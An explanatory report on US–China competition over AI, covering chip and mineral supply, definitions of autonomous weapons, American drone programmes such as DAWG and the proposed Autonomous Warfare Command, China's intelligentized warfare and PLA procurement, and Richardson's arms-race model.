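# US–China competition and the growth of robotic militaries, AI surveillance and resource extraction

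## What are the United States and China competing over?

The United States and China have the world's two largest economies and its two largest military budgets. Since the late 2010s both governments have treated artificial intelligence (AI) as a source of national power. They compete over AI research, over the chips, minerals and electricity that AI needs, and over the weapons, police systems and factories that it can run. China's State Council, the country's cabinet, called AI "a new focus of international competition" in its national AI plan of July 2017, translated in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). In September 2026 President Donald Trump said "whoever wins AI, wins", according to The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026).

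Neither government has specified what the winner would gain. A country can lead in language models and lag in drones, and a lead in one field may do little for the other. Taiwan is a more concrete stake. China claims the island, the United States sells it arms, and Taiwanese factories make most of the world's most advanced chips. Military planners on both sides prepare hardest for a war there.

### From chips and power to weapons, policing and factories

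Developing AI requires compute, the processing power that advanced chips supply for training and running AI. To train a large model, a company may run tens of thousands of these chips for months, in a data centre that draws as much electricity as a city. With enough compute, data and engineering skill, it can produce a frontier model, one of the most capable general AI models of its time. Mythos, from the US company Anthropic, is an example. The Straits Times reports that China has voiced concern that someone could use the model's hacking ability against Chinese interests.

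Armed forces use AI to find targets in images, steer drones and plan supplies. Police use it to match faces and search records, and manufacturers use it to run robots. Many of these jobs do not need a frontier model. A small model on a cheap chip can enable a drone to recognise a tank, and the drone's usefulness depends at least as much on motors, batteries and the number of drones a factory can make. The link between frontier AI and robotic forces (military units built around uncrewed air, sea or land vehicles, whether steered by people or software) is therefore looser than talk of a single "AI race" implies.

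The United States is strong near the start of the chain. US companies, above all Nvidia, design the leading AI chips, and US companies also own the larger share of the world's AI compute and train most of the strongest models. China is strong in the physical parts. It generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, makes most of the world's small commercial drones, and refines most of the world's rare earths. Some of these seventeen metals are essential to the strong magnets in motors, drones and missiles. The Straits Times reports that experts at bodies including the International Energy Agency estimate that China controls roughly 80% of several critical layers of robot hardware, including these magnets and the actuators that move a humanoid robot's limbs. Chinese restrictions on magnet exports have already affected Optimus, the humanoid robot made by the US carmaker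 Tesla.

Each country is also working on the areas where it is weaker. In 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a language model that almost matched its leading American rivals. A White House official accused Moonshot of obtaining Nvidia chips illegally and using them remotely through Thailand. The Chinese government has disputed such allegations, and Moonshot has not responded. If the accusation is right, Kimi K3 is evidence that Chinese developers are skilled but still depend on American chips. China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), share this dependence. At least seven university laboratories that support the PLA have tried to get advanced Nvidia chips.

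### Who decides to fire, and other terms

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. An example is a drone that circles over an area and dives on any vehicle its software classifies as a tank. The definition follows the U.S. Department of Defense's directive governing such weapons, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023).

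The directive classifies weapons by who picks the target, not by how sophisticated the machine is. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, either individually or as a specific group, such as a particular flotilla of enemy ships. A missile with advanced guidance is therefore semi-autonomous if it homes in on the one ship its operator chose. A model of tank does not count as a specific group, so a drone that hunts for any tank of a certain model is autonomous, even if its software is crude. The directive does not apply to mines, cyber operations or unarmed vehicles, so a military can add thousands of robots for scouting and supply without adding any autonomous weapons.

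Two common phrases describe the human role. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack, as when an operator watches a drone's video and confirms the target before the drone fires. With a human on the loop, a person supervises and can stop attacks, as when a sailor stands ready to halt a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles by itself. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* matches "in the loop" roughly to the Pentagon's semi-autonomous category and "on the loop" most closely to its operator-supervised category. The gun is still an autonomous weapon system by the Pentagon's definition because it can fire without further human input. The usefulness of the sailor's supervision depends on how many seconds there are to intervene.

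Other governments have defined autonomous weapons differently, and for years they had no shared wording. In September 2026 a UN expert group adopted a report that characterises a lethal autonomous weapon system, in substance, as weapons and other components that together can identify, select and attack a target without intervention by the person operating them. 128 countries backed the text, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). China's delegate welcomed the report at a preparatory meeting the following week, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The wording is not yet binding. In November governments gave themselves two years to develop an instrument but no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation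 despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

In international relations, a security dilemma is a situation in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe, so the other responds in kind. Suppose China stations armed drones along its coast to keep foreign fleets away. American planners see preparations for an attack on Taiwan and send their own drones to the region, which Chinese planners then see as a threat to the coast. This can happen even if neither side wants a war. An arms race is an unusually fast military buildup by two or more rivals, each reacting to the other, like the contest in battleships between Britain and Germany before 1914. Two countries that build quickly at the same time for unrelated reasons are not in an arms race.

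Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at almost all intellectual work, such as a system that could plan better than any general staff and invent weapons better than any laboratory. No company has shown such a system, but the idea already affects the rivalry, because anyone who believes its first owner could dominate every rival has reason to take large risks for a small lead.

### The rivalry since 2017

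Under the AI plan that China's State Council issued in 2017, the country was to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, reach a world-leading level in some technologies by 2025, and become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. The State Council included national defence among the fields of application and called for civilian and military researchers to share results with each other. It also acknowledged, in DigiChina's translation, that China still lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips.

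In 2022, the United States restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China on national security grounds. In 2025, the two governments fought over tariffs, and China used its hold on critical minerals as leverage. They reached a truce that October, as CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) recounts.

Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, then met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November, with a fourth meeting due in Miami in December. At the first two meetings, they agreed to extend the truce to 10 January 2027 and to communicate better about AI risks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. But Washington tightened its chip restrictions again only days before Shenzhen, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University considered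 the Shenzhen meeting the friendliest of the year but still expected no change in America's basic choice to compete with China, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*.

### Three causal claims and two opposed theses

Critics of the rivalry claim that it drives both countries to build robotic forces, extend AI surveillance, and extract more minerals and energy. These are separate claims, since rivalry might explain most of the spending on drones but very little of the spending on police cameras.

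Another dispute is over whether competition makes dangerous uses of AI more or less common. A use of AI is dangerous here if its failure could kill people, widen a crisis or leave nobody in control, and if the people responsible deploy it before they have tested it well enough or settled who can stop it. According to the acceleration thesis, competition makes such uses more common because each side fears coming second, so generals shorten trials, companies release models early, and governments drop rules that might slow their own developers. According to the restraint thesis, both sides have reason to hold back and bargain because each can hurt the other, by retaliating in war or by cutting off chips or minerals. A government also has a selfish reason to be cautious about machines that its own commanders cannot control.

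Both camps can cite events from 2026. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay that described AI as an existential threat. He promised to slow his company's most advanced work and called for more regulation. Trump rejected new guardrails and dismissed the warnings as "a hoax", The Straits Times reports, while the authorities in Beijing called the essay "fearmongering" and accused American AI laboratories of "malicious competition". At their Washington summit in late September, Trump and Xi agreed to open a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. The rejections fit the acceleration thesis, though a president may oppose regulation for commercial reasons unrelated to China. The agreement to talk is consistent with the restraint thesis but requires little of either government. A case in which the rival's behaviour determined whether someone chose speed or caution would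 be better evidence for either thesis.

### How to tell whether rivalry is the cause

Both countries might have built drones and surveillance cameras and opened mines even without the rivalry. Four kinds of evidence help separate the rivalry's effects from what would have happened anyway: when each country acted, the reasons it gave, how it responded to the other's moves, and how states outside the rivalry behaved.

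China's State Council was already worried about high-end chips in 2017, five years before the American restrictions, so the restrictions cannot have created China's wish for its own chip industry, though they may well have made it more urgent. Rivalry can affect the speed, scale or form of a programme that began for other reasons, and a sound causal claim has to specify which of these rivalry affected.

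Stated reasons are easy to find but hard to trust, because companies and institutes can benefit from citing a foreign rival. An American company can point to China to argue for lighter regulation, and a Chinese institute can point to the United States to argue for a larger grant. Such documents are most useful when they give different reasons for different things, as the State Council's 2017 plan does. One passage presents AI as a matter of international competition and national security. Another, which mentions no foreign rival, discusses population ageing, medical care and "effectively maintaining social stability", and praises AI's ability to "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner". The plan supports the claim that competition was a motive for military AI. For surveillance, it suggests a domestic motive, at least in what the Chinese leadership was willing to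 publish.

Reactions to the rival's moves are stronger evidence, provided that they are specific. If one country orders a new class of drone and the other soon pays for a defence against that class, the timing is unlikely to be a coincidence, whereas budgets that both rise year after year may well be. A cut would be the most informative case, because if one side cancels or delays a programme and the other continues its own unchanged, the rival was probably not the main reason for the programme that continued.

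| Claim | Evidence that the rivalry is the cause | Evidence for another cause |
|---|---|---|
| Rivalry drives robotic forces | Orders that answer the rival's purchases and suit a war over Taiwan | Orders that copy lessons from Ukraine, or similar buying by states with no stake in the rivalry |
| Rivalry drives AI surveillance | New systems that target the rival's agents, companies or sympathisers | Systems that predate the rivalry, or that serve policing, migration control or the suppression of protest |
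| Rivalry drives extraction | Subsidies for mines and power plants that follow the rival's restrictions on supply | Demand from electric cars, households and ordinary industry |

States outside the rivalry serve as a rough comparison group. Ukraine and Russia have built up drone forces because they are at war with each other, and Turkey and Israel had large drone industries before AI became a theme of US–China summits. If such countries adopt the same weapons or cameras at a similar pace, then cheaper technology, local wars or domestic politics probably explain a good part of what the two great powers do as well. The comparison is imperfect because these countries buy Chinese drones and American software and copy the two largest militaries, so the rivalry may have influenced some behaviour that looks independent.

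## What robotic forces are the two countries building?

News about military robots often mixes prototypes with working weapons. A government can display a drone at a parade when it has only a few examples. It orders the drone when it signs a contract and commits money. Units field the drone once they have it in stock, train with it and can repair it, and they use it when they take it into combat. Public information about American forces comes mostly from budgets, plans for new organisations and officials' speeches, while information about Chinese forces comes mostly from parades, doctrine and invitations to bid on military contracts. These sources don't show how many robots either military could send to war immediately.

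### From Replicator to DAWG

In 2023 the Pentagon announced the Replicator Initiative, a programme to field thousands of attritable drones, which are uncrewed vehicles cheap enough to lose in combat. The Pentagon said the programme was a response to China. The Chinese navy has more ships than the American navy and would fight near its own coast, and American planners hoped that large numbers of cheap drones would offset both advantages.

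By 2025 the programme was struggling. According to the Defense One commentary *The Pentagon’s $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare*, the drones the Pentagon chose had persistent technical faults, connected poorly with existing command systems, and cost too much and took too long to build in large numbers. Many of the systems on offer turned out to be unfinished or only concepts. The Pentagon also failed to buy software that could direct large groups of different drones.

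The missing software was perhaps the most serious gap. If every drone needs its own pilot, a thousand drones need a thousand pilots and as many radio links, which an enemy can jam. With orchestration software, one operator could give a whole group a task, such as searching a stretch of sea, and the drones would divide the area among themselves.

Replicator also had no budget line of its own, so officials kept moving money from other programmes, and members of Congress complained that they could not see the drones' lifetime costs. The commentary gives no test results, so it is better evidence of what critics thought had gone wrong than of how often particular drones failed. In late 2025 the Pentagon dissolved Replicator and moved its work to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), which some sources call the Defense Autonomous Working Group.

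DAWG's main job is to test and select technology. Jules Hurst, the Pentagon's acting comptroller, called it a "pathfinder" whose staff try out drones and control software and tell the companies that make them what to change, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons*. The armed services will run many of the resulting programmes. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who briefed reporters alongside Hurst, said the Pentagon does not want to buy one design for years because drone technology now changes within weeks. Software that can run on many kinds of cheap drone suits this approach. Shield AI, for example, is to fit its Hivemind piloting software to LUCAS, a low-cost American attack drone.

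Outsiders can't easily judge how well any of this works. Breaking Defense's *‘Truly concerns me’: DAWG director warns funding lapse could kill ‘momentum’* reports that DAWG's director, Lieutenant General Steven Marks, told a conference that all of DAWG's systems are classified. He also described an Army Special Forces group in Alabama that was exercising with six to eight different drone systems. Each system required its own skills, and the soldiers wanted the military to pick one or two. Using so many systems can make it hard to train operators, even when a force has plenty of drones.

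### A $54.6 billion request

DAWG received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026. For fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, the Trump administration asked Congress for $54.6 billion for DAWG, about 240 times as much. American drone spending as a whole would grow more slowly, because the armed services had always bought drones through their own budgets. The Pentagon's total request for drones, counter-drone weapons and related systems rose roughly fourfold, from $16.5 billion to more than $70 billion, which would be the largest American investment in such weapons to date.

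Only $1 billion of DAWG's money was in the base budget, which goes through the yearly appropriations process. The other $53.6 billion depended on a reconciliation bill, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG*. Reconciliation lets the Senate pass certain spending and tax measures with a simple majority instead of the 60 votes that most bills need to overcome a filibuster. Hurst said the Pentagon put fast-changing technologies and one-time increases in the reconciliation bill because it would have more freedom over when to commit the money. This was a political gamble because the plan needed a Republican majority willing to pass the bill.

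The same $53.6 billion appears in news reports under several names, including DAWG, the Drone Dominance initiative and drone production. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, broke it down as follows:

| Purpose | Billion dollars |
|---|---|
| Buying uncrewed systems | 16.9 |
| Defences against uncrewed systems | 14.4 |
| Contested logistics (supplying forces under attack) | 13.5 |
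| Collaborative autonomy (software that lets machines work together) | 4.5 |
| Institutional systems and personnel | 4.3 |

Less than a third of the money would therefore buy uncrewed vehicles.

In October Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told an Army conference that he wanted roughly $50 billion in reconciliation funding for autonomous and robotic systems. Oliverio treated this as separate from the $53.6 billion for drones, but noted that the budget request did not establish whether the two were the same money. They very probably are, because Breaking Defense and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) both place the $53.6 billion inside the $350 billion reconciliation package, and neither mentions a second sum of that size for drones. Adding the two figures would give a drone budget of more than $100 billion, and nobody appears to have requested that much.

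Hegseth also said that the Pentagon would be dealing with hundreds of thousands of one-way attack drones this year and millions in later years. A one-way attack drone destroys itself when it hits its target. At $100,000 each, the entire $16.9 billion for uncrewed systems would pay for 169,000 drones. To get a million for the same money, the Pentagon would need an average price below $17,000. That price is plausible for small, short-range drones but much harder to achieve for drones that have to cross a strait and sink a ship.

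By early December Congress had approved neither part of the request. Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections on 3 November and will take control in January. Adam Smith, the incoming chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, rejected any defence budget above $1 trillion, according to Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump’s $1.5 trillion defense budget to be blocked by democrats*. Trump urged the Senate to pass the reconciliation bill "IMMEDIATELY", before the new Congress sits, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Urges Senate To Move ‘Immediately’ On $350 Billion Defense Reconciliation Bill*. But Mike Rogers, the Republican who still chairs the House committee, said a $350 billion bill was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026).

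Republicans on the Senate Appropriations Committee have offered a smaller alternative. Their bill would move nearly $69 billion from the reconciliation request into the regular budget, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. The bill includes $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone weapons, including an additional $3 billion for DAWG. If that comes on top of the $1 billion in the base request, DAWG would have about $4 billion, some 18 times its previous budget but only 7% of what the administration wanted. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the committee argued that progress on drones and munitions requires steady yearly increases, which "one-time infusions of cash alone" cannot provide.

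The bill was still a committee draft in mid-November. The Pentagon was running on stopgap funding that expires on 11 December, and Legal 500 sees a growing risk that Congress will extend such funding for the whole year. Stopgap laws generally hold spending near the previous year's level and prevent new programmes from starting, so DAWG would lose more than most. Marks said he worried most about getting nothing, because the group would then lose momentum.

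### The proposed Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command, or AutoWarCom, to speed up the adoption of robots across the armed forces. According to *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), a four-star commander, the highest peacetime rank, would lead it with "service-like authorities", meaning powers like those the Army or Navy has over its own equipment and people. Hegseth wants operators at the front to work directly with engineers and control more of the money, so that a drone that fails can soon return in a better version. He also announced new career paths for specialists in robotic systems.

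The command does not exist yet. A team called Project Agincourt has a year to prepare it. Its leaders are Owen West, on leave as head of the Defense Innovation Unit, which links the Pentagon with technology companies, and Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL. They sent senior Pentagon officials a one-page memo on 30 November, as Vincent reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). The memo set deadlines of 4 December for instructions on career fields in robotics, 31 December for talks with Congress about the command's powers, and 7 January 2027 for sending Trump a nominee for commander. The command should be able to do its basic job, a stage called initial operational capability, by 1 October 2027.

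The Pentagon needs a law to establish a full unified combatant command. West and Strasiser wrote that if Congress does not pass one, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has. AutoWarCom could then begin as a weaker body, without a secure budget or lasting control over purchases, roughly the position Replicator was in. AutoWarCom also depends heavily on Hegseth. In November, House Republicans blocked an attempt to impeach him by only 211 votes to 204, Defense Daily reports.

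The approved mission includes "winning the cost exchange". Marks gave the example of a $100,000 drone attacking a $2 billion ship. An attacker could lose thousands of such drones and still come out ahead if one disabled the ship. Defenders who have to shoot down cheap drones with expensive missiles lose money even when they succeed. The Pentagon wants cheap weapons to impose such costs on its enemies, and cheap defences to avoid paying them itself.

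American officials now give more reasons for building military robots than they did in 2023, which matters for judging how much each country's buildup drives the other's. Replicator was a response to China, whereas Hegseth presented AutoWarCom as a lesson from Ukraine, and Marks cited both Ukraine and the American war with Iran. US Southern Command, which covers Latin America and the Caribbean, has set up its own autonomous warfare command.

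### Hellscape and the Taiwan Strait

The best-known American plan for using drones against China is Hellscape. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who had recently taken command of US forces in the Indo-Pacific, described it to The Washington Post in 2024. If China tried to invade Taiwan, he wanted to fill the Taiwan Strait with uncrewed weapons to delay the invasion for about a month while the rest of the American military prepared and arrived. He declined to give details.

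An invading Chinese army would have to cross the Taiwan Strait, which is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest, in ships that carry thousands of soldiers and their supplies. Uncrewed boats and submarines could attack these ships while aerial drones attacked their escorts and landing craft. Most of the drones would be lost, but the plan could still succeed if enough troop ships sank or turned back, or if China used up so many missiles on cheap targets that it had few left for crewed ships.

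The small quadcopters common in Ukraine would not be enough for this kind of battle, partly because many fly only a few kilometres. The United States would need longer-range drones, or it would have to store drones on Taiwan, on nearby islands or aboard ships before the war began, where Chinese missiles could reach them. Jamming can also cut a drone off from its operator. The drone can then turn back, continue towards a target the operator has already chosen, or look for a target itself. A drone that looks for its own target is an autonomous weapon system, so a commander who expects heavy jamming has a practical reason to want autonomy even with enough pilots for every drone.

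### Obstacles inside the American military

In August 2026 the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research institute, published *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), which examines why the Pentagon has trouble adopting such machines. Steckler drew on his experience as an Army aviation officer and on interviews with experts in the Pentagon, the Ukrainian armed forces, industry and universities. He found that the American military mostly uses AI for narrow jobs, helping people process data for intelligence, targeting and logistics. Drones can do more on their own than before but still need a lot of attention from their pilots.

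Some of the obstacles are institutional. Steckler argues that decades without an equal opponent have left the military with fixed habits, a slow bureaucracy and a weakened industrial base. Its officers learned to fight with small numbers of expensive aircraft and ships. To use hundreds of thousands of drones, they would have to rewrite doctrine, reorganise units, retrain soldiers and change how supply works. A larger budget can pay for these changes, but they would still take time.

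Steckler thinks a war with China would remove many of these barriers, because politicians would spend freely and commanders would accept more risk. But American factories still could not mass-produce autonomous drones without alternatives to Chinese components, and he finds that these alternatives do not yet exist. Most of the rare-earth magnets in drone motors, for example, come from China. The war might also end before the factories and units had changed, which is a serious problem for Hellscape because it has to work in the first weeks.

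Steckler relies on interviews, which can identify obstacles but cannot show how many months each one adds or which one the Pentagon should remove first. His findings fit Marks's complaint about incompatible drones and the outcome of Replicator, which had high-level support but still failed to produce what was promised. Steckler recommends modernising tests and oversight instead of abolishing them, arguing that soldiers will use a weapon less if they do not trust it.

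### Intelligentized warfare

China's military robots are part of a broader concept that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) calls intelligentized warfare, in which weapons, targeting, command and logistics all use AI. Chinese leaders describe military modernisation in three stages: mechanization, in which an army acquires advanced machinery; informatization, in which it connects its forces through networks and data; and intelligentization, in which it adds AI and other new technologies. The PLA is working on the last two at the same time.

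The concept of "intelligentized" warfare starts from the belief that information decides modern wars. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) links it to two ideas about combat. In system destruction warfare, the PLA tries to paralyse an enemy by hitting the parts that hold its forces together, such as communication networks, sensors and command posts. In multi-domain precision warfare, AI helps to find and strike the weak points in the enemy's system. Against an American fleet, for example, software might combine satellite images, radio signals and sonar to identify the ship or satellite that the others rely on for targeting data. A missile from a crewed aircraft could then hit that target as well as a drone could. A military can therefore become far more "intelligentized" without adding robots.

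China's aim is older than the current American programmes. In 2011, the PLA's official dictionary defined an "AI weapon" as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy targets automatically, according to Kania's *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation* (2020). This is close to the American definition of an autonomous weapon system, though Chinese military writers emphasise the weapon's intelligence more than the absence of an operator. In 2017, Xi told the Communist Party's congress to accelerate military intelligentization. In 2022, he called for faster development of uncrewed, intelligent combat forces. The party's proposals for the 2026–2030 five-year plan repeated that call and added one for ways to counter such forces.

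Kania identified several motives. Chinese strategists feared falling behind the United States, which PLA texts call the "powerful adversary", but they also followed military trends around the world and saw a chance to overtake stronger armies while the technology was new. According to Probasco and colleagues, the PLA also sees decision-support software, which analyses a situation and suggests what to do, as a way to make up for weaknesses in its officer corps. The PLA may therefore want such software whatever its rivals are doing.

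### What China has displayed and rehearsed

China's military parade of September 2025 prominently featured uncrewed vehicles. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* lists robotic land vehicles, aerial and underwater drones, and uncrewed combat aircraft that can accompany crewed jets. The usual plan is for a pilot to send the uncrewed aircraft ahead to scout, jam or shoot, so that the enemy's first missiles hit it instead of the crewed jet. The United States is developing aircraft called "collaborative combat aircraft" for the same role.

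More systems appeared in 2026. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, described several of them in its annual report in November, according to the Syrian state news agency SANA. Jiutian is a large uncrewed aircraft that can release and coordinate swarms of small drones. Carrying the drones close to their target saves their batteries, which addresses the range problem that Hellscape also faces, but the carrier itself is a large target for air defences. The commission also mentioned autonomous underwater vehicles and Atlas, an AI-supported drone swarm.

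In exercises in 2026, the PLA used crewed and uncrewed systems together, AI to recognise targets and distribute fire among them, and software to support commanders' decisions. This is stronger evidence than a parade, because soldiers at least practised with the technology. But exercises can be scripted, and the SANA account does not include results such as how often the software identified the wrong target or how it coped with jamming.

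Congress created the commission to watch for threats to national security in the relationship with China, and its report's stark conclusions should be read with that purpose in mind. Gertz reports in *China speeding up U.S. subversion, global expansion, report warns* that the commission found Chinese forces were making steady progress towards readiness for an invasion of Taiwan in 2027, despite large purges of the military leadership. That readiness would not show whether Xi intends to order an invasion. Kania warned that the PLA, for its part, may disclose weapons selectively to send a signal, or even to mislead.

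Some uncrewed Chinese weapons have been in service for years. In 2020 Kania described the GJ-1 and GJ-2, armed drones that the Chinese air force uses for reconnaissance and precision strikes. Chinese engineers had reportedly also converted old tanks and aircraft to run by remote control or with some autonomy. The converted aircraft might help overwhelm Taiwan's air defences, which would have to fire at them even with no pilot aboard. Kania found no direct evidence at the time that the PLA had formally fielded a weapon that fully met its own definition of an AI weapon. The technology has since advanced, but experts told Euronews in *‘AI is the key to global power status’* (2026) that the extent of China's military AI remained unclear.

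### What the PLA has asked companies to build

Procurement notices are in some ways more revealing than parades. Probasco and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals, notices in which a buyer describes what it wants and invites companies to bid, that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. The researchers found the relevant notices with keyword searches and a language model, used a language model to translate them into English, and then read a large subset themselves. They checked the translations against the Chinese text.

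Most of the Chinese requests that the researchers analysed concern finding things and deciding what to do about them. American doctrine divides targeting into six steps: find a target, fix its position and identity, track it, choose a weapon and a time, attack, and assess the damage. The requests concentrate on the first three. Many are for software that combines data from several sensors to follow ships, or picks out submarines in sonar recordings. The researchers think China is trying to counter American strengths at sea and in space, because submarines and satellites would matter greatly in a war over Taiwan.

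A few requests concern robotic forces directly. One was for a system that could control more than 80 airborne vehicles at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Another was for software that supports deep reinforcement learning, a method in which a program improves by trial and error, and that takes feedback from people or software agents on how to schedule forces. Replicator lacked these orchestration tools. The PLA wanted them in 2023 and 2024, so Chinese and American planners had reached similar conclusions about what swarms need. The notices do not show whether any company delivered a system that works.

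Most of the projects had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months. The researchers interpret this as the PLA experimenting with quick prototypes from commercial companies that had not worked for the military before. In a separate study of contract awards from the same two years, CSET found 2,857 AI-related awards and 1,560 organisations that won at least one. The PLA is therefore buying from a wide range of suppliers, as DAWG hopes to do, although the number of suppliers is weak evidence of the value of what they sold.

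The study is limited because the researchers had no access to classified documents and found no requests for major weapons among the public ones. They also left most requests for robots and autonomous vehicles to later reports, so their results describe a robotic force's sensors and communications much better than its size. They did not count requests by type of technology because many notices were too vague. In the notices about space, the Chinese word for "target" may mean only an object that a sensor detects. Outsiders cannot easily check the findings, since the notices are no longer online and the researchers withheld citations because the documents are sensitive.

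Chinese specialists have written openly about their own difficulties with military AI. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* drew on 59 articles that PLA officers, defence engineers and academics published between 2020 and 2022. These writers saw AI as a unique opportunity to catch up with the United States or surpass it, but they also described a range of problems in developing and deploying it. American analysts who read only about the opportunity will overrate the PLA, although Chinese writers who want larger research budgets have some reason to stress the problems.

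### How the two forces compare

| Stage | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed | Cheap attack drones such as LUCAS; DAWG's own systems are classified | Combat aircraft, ground and undersea vehicles, the Jiutian carrier and the Atlas swarm |
| Ordered | $225.9 million for DAWG in fiscal 2026; $54.6 billion requested for 2027 but not approved | 2,857 AI-related contract awards in 2023–2024, across many kinds of technology |
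| Fielded | Many drone types that work poorly together and need close attention from pilots | Armed drones such as the GJ-2; numbers of the newer systems unknown |
| Used | AI that processes data for airstrikes, most recently in Iran | Exercises; no publicly known combat use by the PLA |

China has the clearer advantage in production. Its companies lead in small commercial drones and make many of the parts that American manufacturers would need to expand rapidly. In a long war, a side that can replace its losses every month could outlast one with better drones but no spares. A factory that makes camera drones can switch to small attack drones fairly easily, but it cannot switch to undersea vehicles or combat aircraft, for which China depends on specialised defence companies. The Pentagon knows that its own production is weak. The administration's reconciliation package included $113.1 billion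 for the defence industrial base, MeriTalk reports, but that funding is now as uncertain as the money for drones.

The United States has far more combat experience. PLA forces have not fought a major war since China invaded Vietnam in 1979, whereas American forces used AI tools in the war with Iran in 2026. Steckler found that these tools greatly increased the speed and scale of airstrikes but neither brought strategic success nor changed how the United States fights. The war is also a limited guide to a conflict in the Pacific, because Iran could not threaten American satellites and fleets as China could, and it did not have to move an army across a strait.

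Combat experience also produces data. Software learns to recognise a tank from many images, including some in which the tank is burning, camouflaged or half hidden by smoke, and peacetime exercises supply few images of this kind. Chinese researchers consider the shortage of realistic and varied data an obstacle to better perception in uncrewed systems, according to SANA's account of the commission's report, and they could learn from the performance of Russian drones in Ukraine. One PLA request in the CSET collection was for software that rapidly translates Ukrainian texts, documents and images, a small sign that the PLA, like the Pentagon, is studying that war closely.

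China is also short of computing power. The commission considers the gap significant and attributes it mainly to American export restrictions, according to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI*. The shortage should most affect the PLA's plans for large models that process news, images and intelligence for commanders, and matter less for drones that need only a small model.

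The degree of autonomy is the hardest point to compare. Kania noted that nobody can tell from a vehicle's appearance whether software or a remote operator controls it. Film of a swarm doesn't show this either. A swarm can take off, keep formation and avoid collisions by itself and still be only semi-autonomous by the Pentagon's definition. Steckler found that American pilots remain heavily involved, which suggests that most US drones in service are semi-autonomous at most. The PLA's requests for software that finds and tracks targets show interest in more autonomy, but an officer who approves each strike could equally use that software.

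## Is it an arms race?

Both militaries want far more robots than they have, and planners in each country cite the other as a reason. Whether this is an arms race depends on how fast they are building and how much each is reacting to the other. The second is much harder to establish than the first.

### Richardson's model

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker, began writing equations for the causes of war while he served in an ambulance unit during the First World War. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, compares their influence on the study of arms races with that of supply and demand equations on economics. Let x be one country's stock of arms and y its rival's. Then:

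dx/dt = ay − mx + g

dy/dt = bx − ny + h

The term dx/dt is how fast the first country's stock of arms grows. The term ay means that the country reacts to a larger rival stock by adding arms faster. The term mx slows growth, because a larger stock costs more to maintain. The constant g stands for motives that do not depend on the rival's arms, such as an old territorial claim. The equation for dy/dt describes the rival in the same way.

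Suppose that a and b are 0.5, m and n are 1, and g and h are 10. If neither country reacted to the other, each would stop at 10 units, where costs cancel out the other motives. If both react, each country still adds 0.5 × 10 − 10 + 10 = 5 units a year when both have 10. Costs rise faster than the reaction as the stocks grow, so growth slows. Both countries stop at 20 units, where 0.5 × 20 − 20 + 10 = 0, with twice as many units as if neither had reacted.

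| Case | Reaction (a) | Cost (m) | Other motives (g) | Where each side settles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither reacts | 0 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Both react | 0.5 | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| Neither reacts, but other motives are stronger | 0 | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| Both react more strongly than costs restrain them | 1.2 | 1 | 10 | Never |

If only one country reacted to the other, it would settle at 15 and its rival at 10, which would be a buildup in response to a threat but not an arms race.

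Richardson tested the model on the military spending of Europe's two alliances from 1908 to 1914. Spending grew exponentially, as it would in a race that never settles, and he took this as support. Smith points out that spending can also grow this way if each country has a powerful arms industry at home, or if both are reacting to a third country. In the table, two countries that ignore each other but have strong motives of their own reach 20, as do two countries that react to each other. Growth on both sides therefore does not prove that either is reacting to the other.

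Later researchers estimated whether a rival's arms help explain a country's own military spending. Smith reports that most surveys of this work found limited evidence of a stable relationship. India and Pakistan came closer than most to showing one, in data from 1962 to 1997, but the relationship seems to have broken down at about the time both became nuclear powers. The results also depend on choices such as the exchange rate and the period, so researchers can keep adjusting these until they get the answer they expect.

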